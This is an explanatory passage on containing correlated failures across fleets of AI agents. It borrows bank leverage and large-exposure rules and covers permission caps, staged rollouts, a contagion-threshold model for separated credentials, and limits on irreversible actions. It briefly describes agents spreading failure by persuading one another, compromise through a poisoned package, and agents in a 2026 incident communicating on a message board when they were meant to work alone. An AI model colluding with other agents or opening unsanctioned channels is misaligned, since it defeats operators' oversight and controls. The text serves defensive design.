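Two bank rules limit losses without a correlation estimate. The Basel leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, however safe they look. The large-exposure limit stops a bank from risking more than 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital on one borrower or group of connected borrowers. A bank with $8 billion of Tier 1 capital can have up to about $267 billion of exposures in total and up to $2 billion to any one borrower or connected group.

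Such rules are crude. The leverage ratio treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank at its limit has a reason to prefer the risky loan. The large-exposure limit depends on banks correctly identifying connected borrowers. They must group two companies if one controls the other or if one's failure would probably cause the other to fail. An operator could likewise treat all agents that share a credential as a single exposure.

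The simplest limit for agents is a cap on how many can hold a dangerous permission. However correlated their failures are, the total damage they can do with it is at most the number of holders times the most each can damage. The company in the coding example can repair 100 projects a day. If only 100 of its agents, with one project each, can install software, a poisoned package can damage no more projects than the staff can repair in a day. The other agents would have to wait for a person or an authorized agent to install software for them. An authorized agent that installs whatever it is asked to would defeat the cap, so the limit has to cover indirect access too.

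A staged rollout limits how many agents a new version can reach before somebody notices a fault. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages with gradually increasing exposure. Suppose an operator gives an update to ten agents for a day, and a fault in it gives each agent a 20 percent chance of failing. There is an 11 percent chance that all ten work normally and the fault goes unnoticed. With 100 agents, the chance of missing the fault is practically zero, but about 20 agents fail. A staged rollout gives little protection against a flaw that stays dormant until something triggers it weeks later, when the whole fleet has the update.

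### Separated credentials and the contagion threshold

Separate credentials make it harder for one compromised agent to reach the rest. Nagaraj and Lee derive the threshold in Theorem 2.7, using a contagion model of randomly linked agents. If each agent has c links on average and failure passes along each link independently with probability q, a failed agent causes β = cq further failures on average, as long as most of the fleet is still healthy.

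1. If β is below 1, one failure leads to β more, those lead to β², and so on. The total averages 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.8 that is five agents, however large the fleet.
2. If β is above 1, an outbreak may still die out early. Otherwise it grows until it runs short of healthy agents. Let S be the share of the fleet that it finally reaches.
3. An agent escapes only if no link carries the failure to it from that share. The number of links that would do so averages βS and follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that there are none is e^(−βS).
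4. The share that escapes is also 1 − S, so S = 1 − e^(−βS). At β = 2, this gives the earlier figure of about 80 percent.

If the operator divides the fleet into m isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach at most S/m of the fleet. With 16 groups and β = 2, that is 5 percent. This assumes that each agent has as many links within its group as it had in the undivided fleet. If the operator only cuts the links between two halves of a randomly linked fleet, β also falls from 2 to 1, and large outbreaks disappear.

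Nagaraj and Lee caution that the results are approximations for large fleets and that the exact threshold depends on how the agents are linked. The S/m limit also applies only to an outbreak with a single starting point. An attacker who compromises one agent in every group can still reach 80 percent of the fleet.

Agents can also spread a failure by persuading each other through ordinary messages, which separate passwords do not prevent. If each failed agent causes 0.8 further failures through stolen credentials and another 0.4 through persuasion, β is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the failure through both routes. The agents on the message board in OpenAI's July 2026 incident were supposed to be working alone, which shows how hard it is to close this channel.

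### Irreversible actions

Theorem 2.11 covers irreversible harm. A share g of the fleet is exposed to a common shock that occurs with probability p. In a shock, each exposed agent takes an irreversible action with probability φ. All other agents, and exposed agents when there is no shock, do so with a lower probability φ₀. Each such action does harm θ. Prevention of strength k, between 0 and 1, removes a share k of the extra risk from the shock. As in the earlier common-shock derivation, chance differences between agents average out in a very large fleet.

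Harm per agent is then θφ₀ on an ordinary day and rises by θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − k) on a shock day. If shocks are no more frequent than 1 − τ, they again make up p/(1 − τ) of the tail, so the expected shortfall per agent is

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − k) × p/(1 − τ)

Nagaraj and Lee use θ = 1, φ = 50 percent, φ₀ = 1 percent, p = 3 percent and τ = 95 percent. With the whole fleet exposed and no prevention, the result is 0.304. Either exposing half the fleet or adding prevention of strength 0.5 cuts it to 0.157. Doing both cuts it to about 0.08.

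Fleet size again makes no difference. Detection makes no difference either, but only because the theorem assumes that it comes too late. If a person had to approve each irreversible action and stopped 90 percent of the harmful ones, the shortfall would drop from 0.304 to about 0.03. Nagaraj and Lee would count mandatory approval as prevention, so their claim that only structural measures work depends partly on their definitions.

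The paper also qualifies its theorem. If agents can persuade each other, the exposed share can be larger than the operator intended. With a β of 0.8, an intended share of 1 percent grows to about 4.5 percent. Limiting which agents can message each other is therefore another way to reduce the harm.

Taking the permission away from every agent goes further than the formula, because it also removes the baseline risk θφ₀. This makes the agents less useful, but the operator can often restore much of their usefulness by changing what the action does. For example, if "delete" moves a database to storage that the agents can't reach, and a separate system erases it after 30 days, staff have a month to notice that 400 databases disappeared on the same afternoon.
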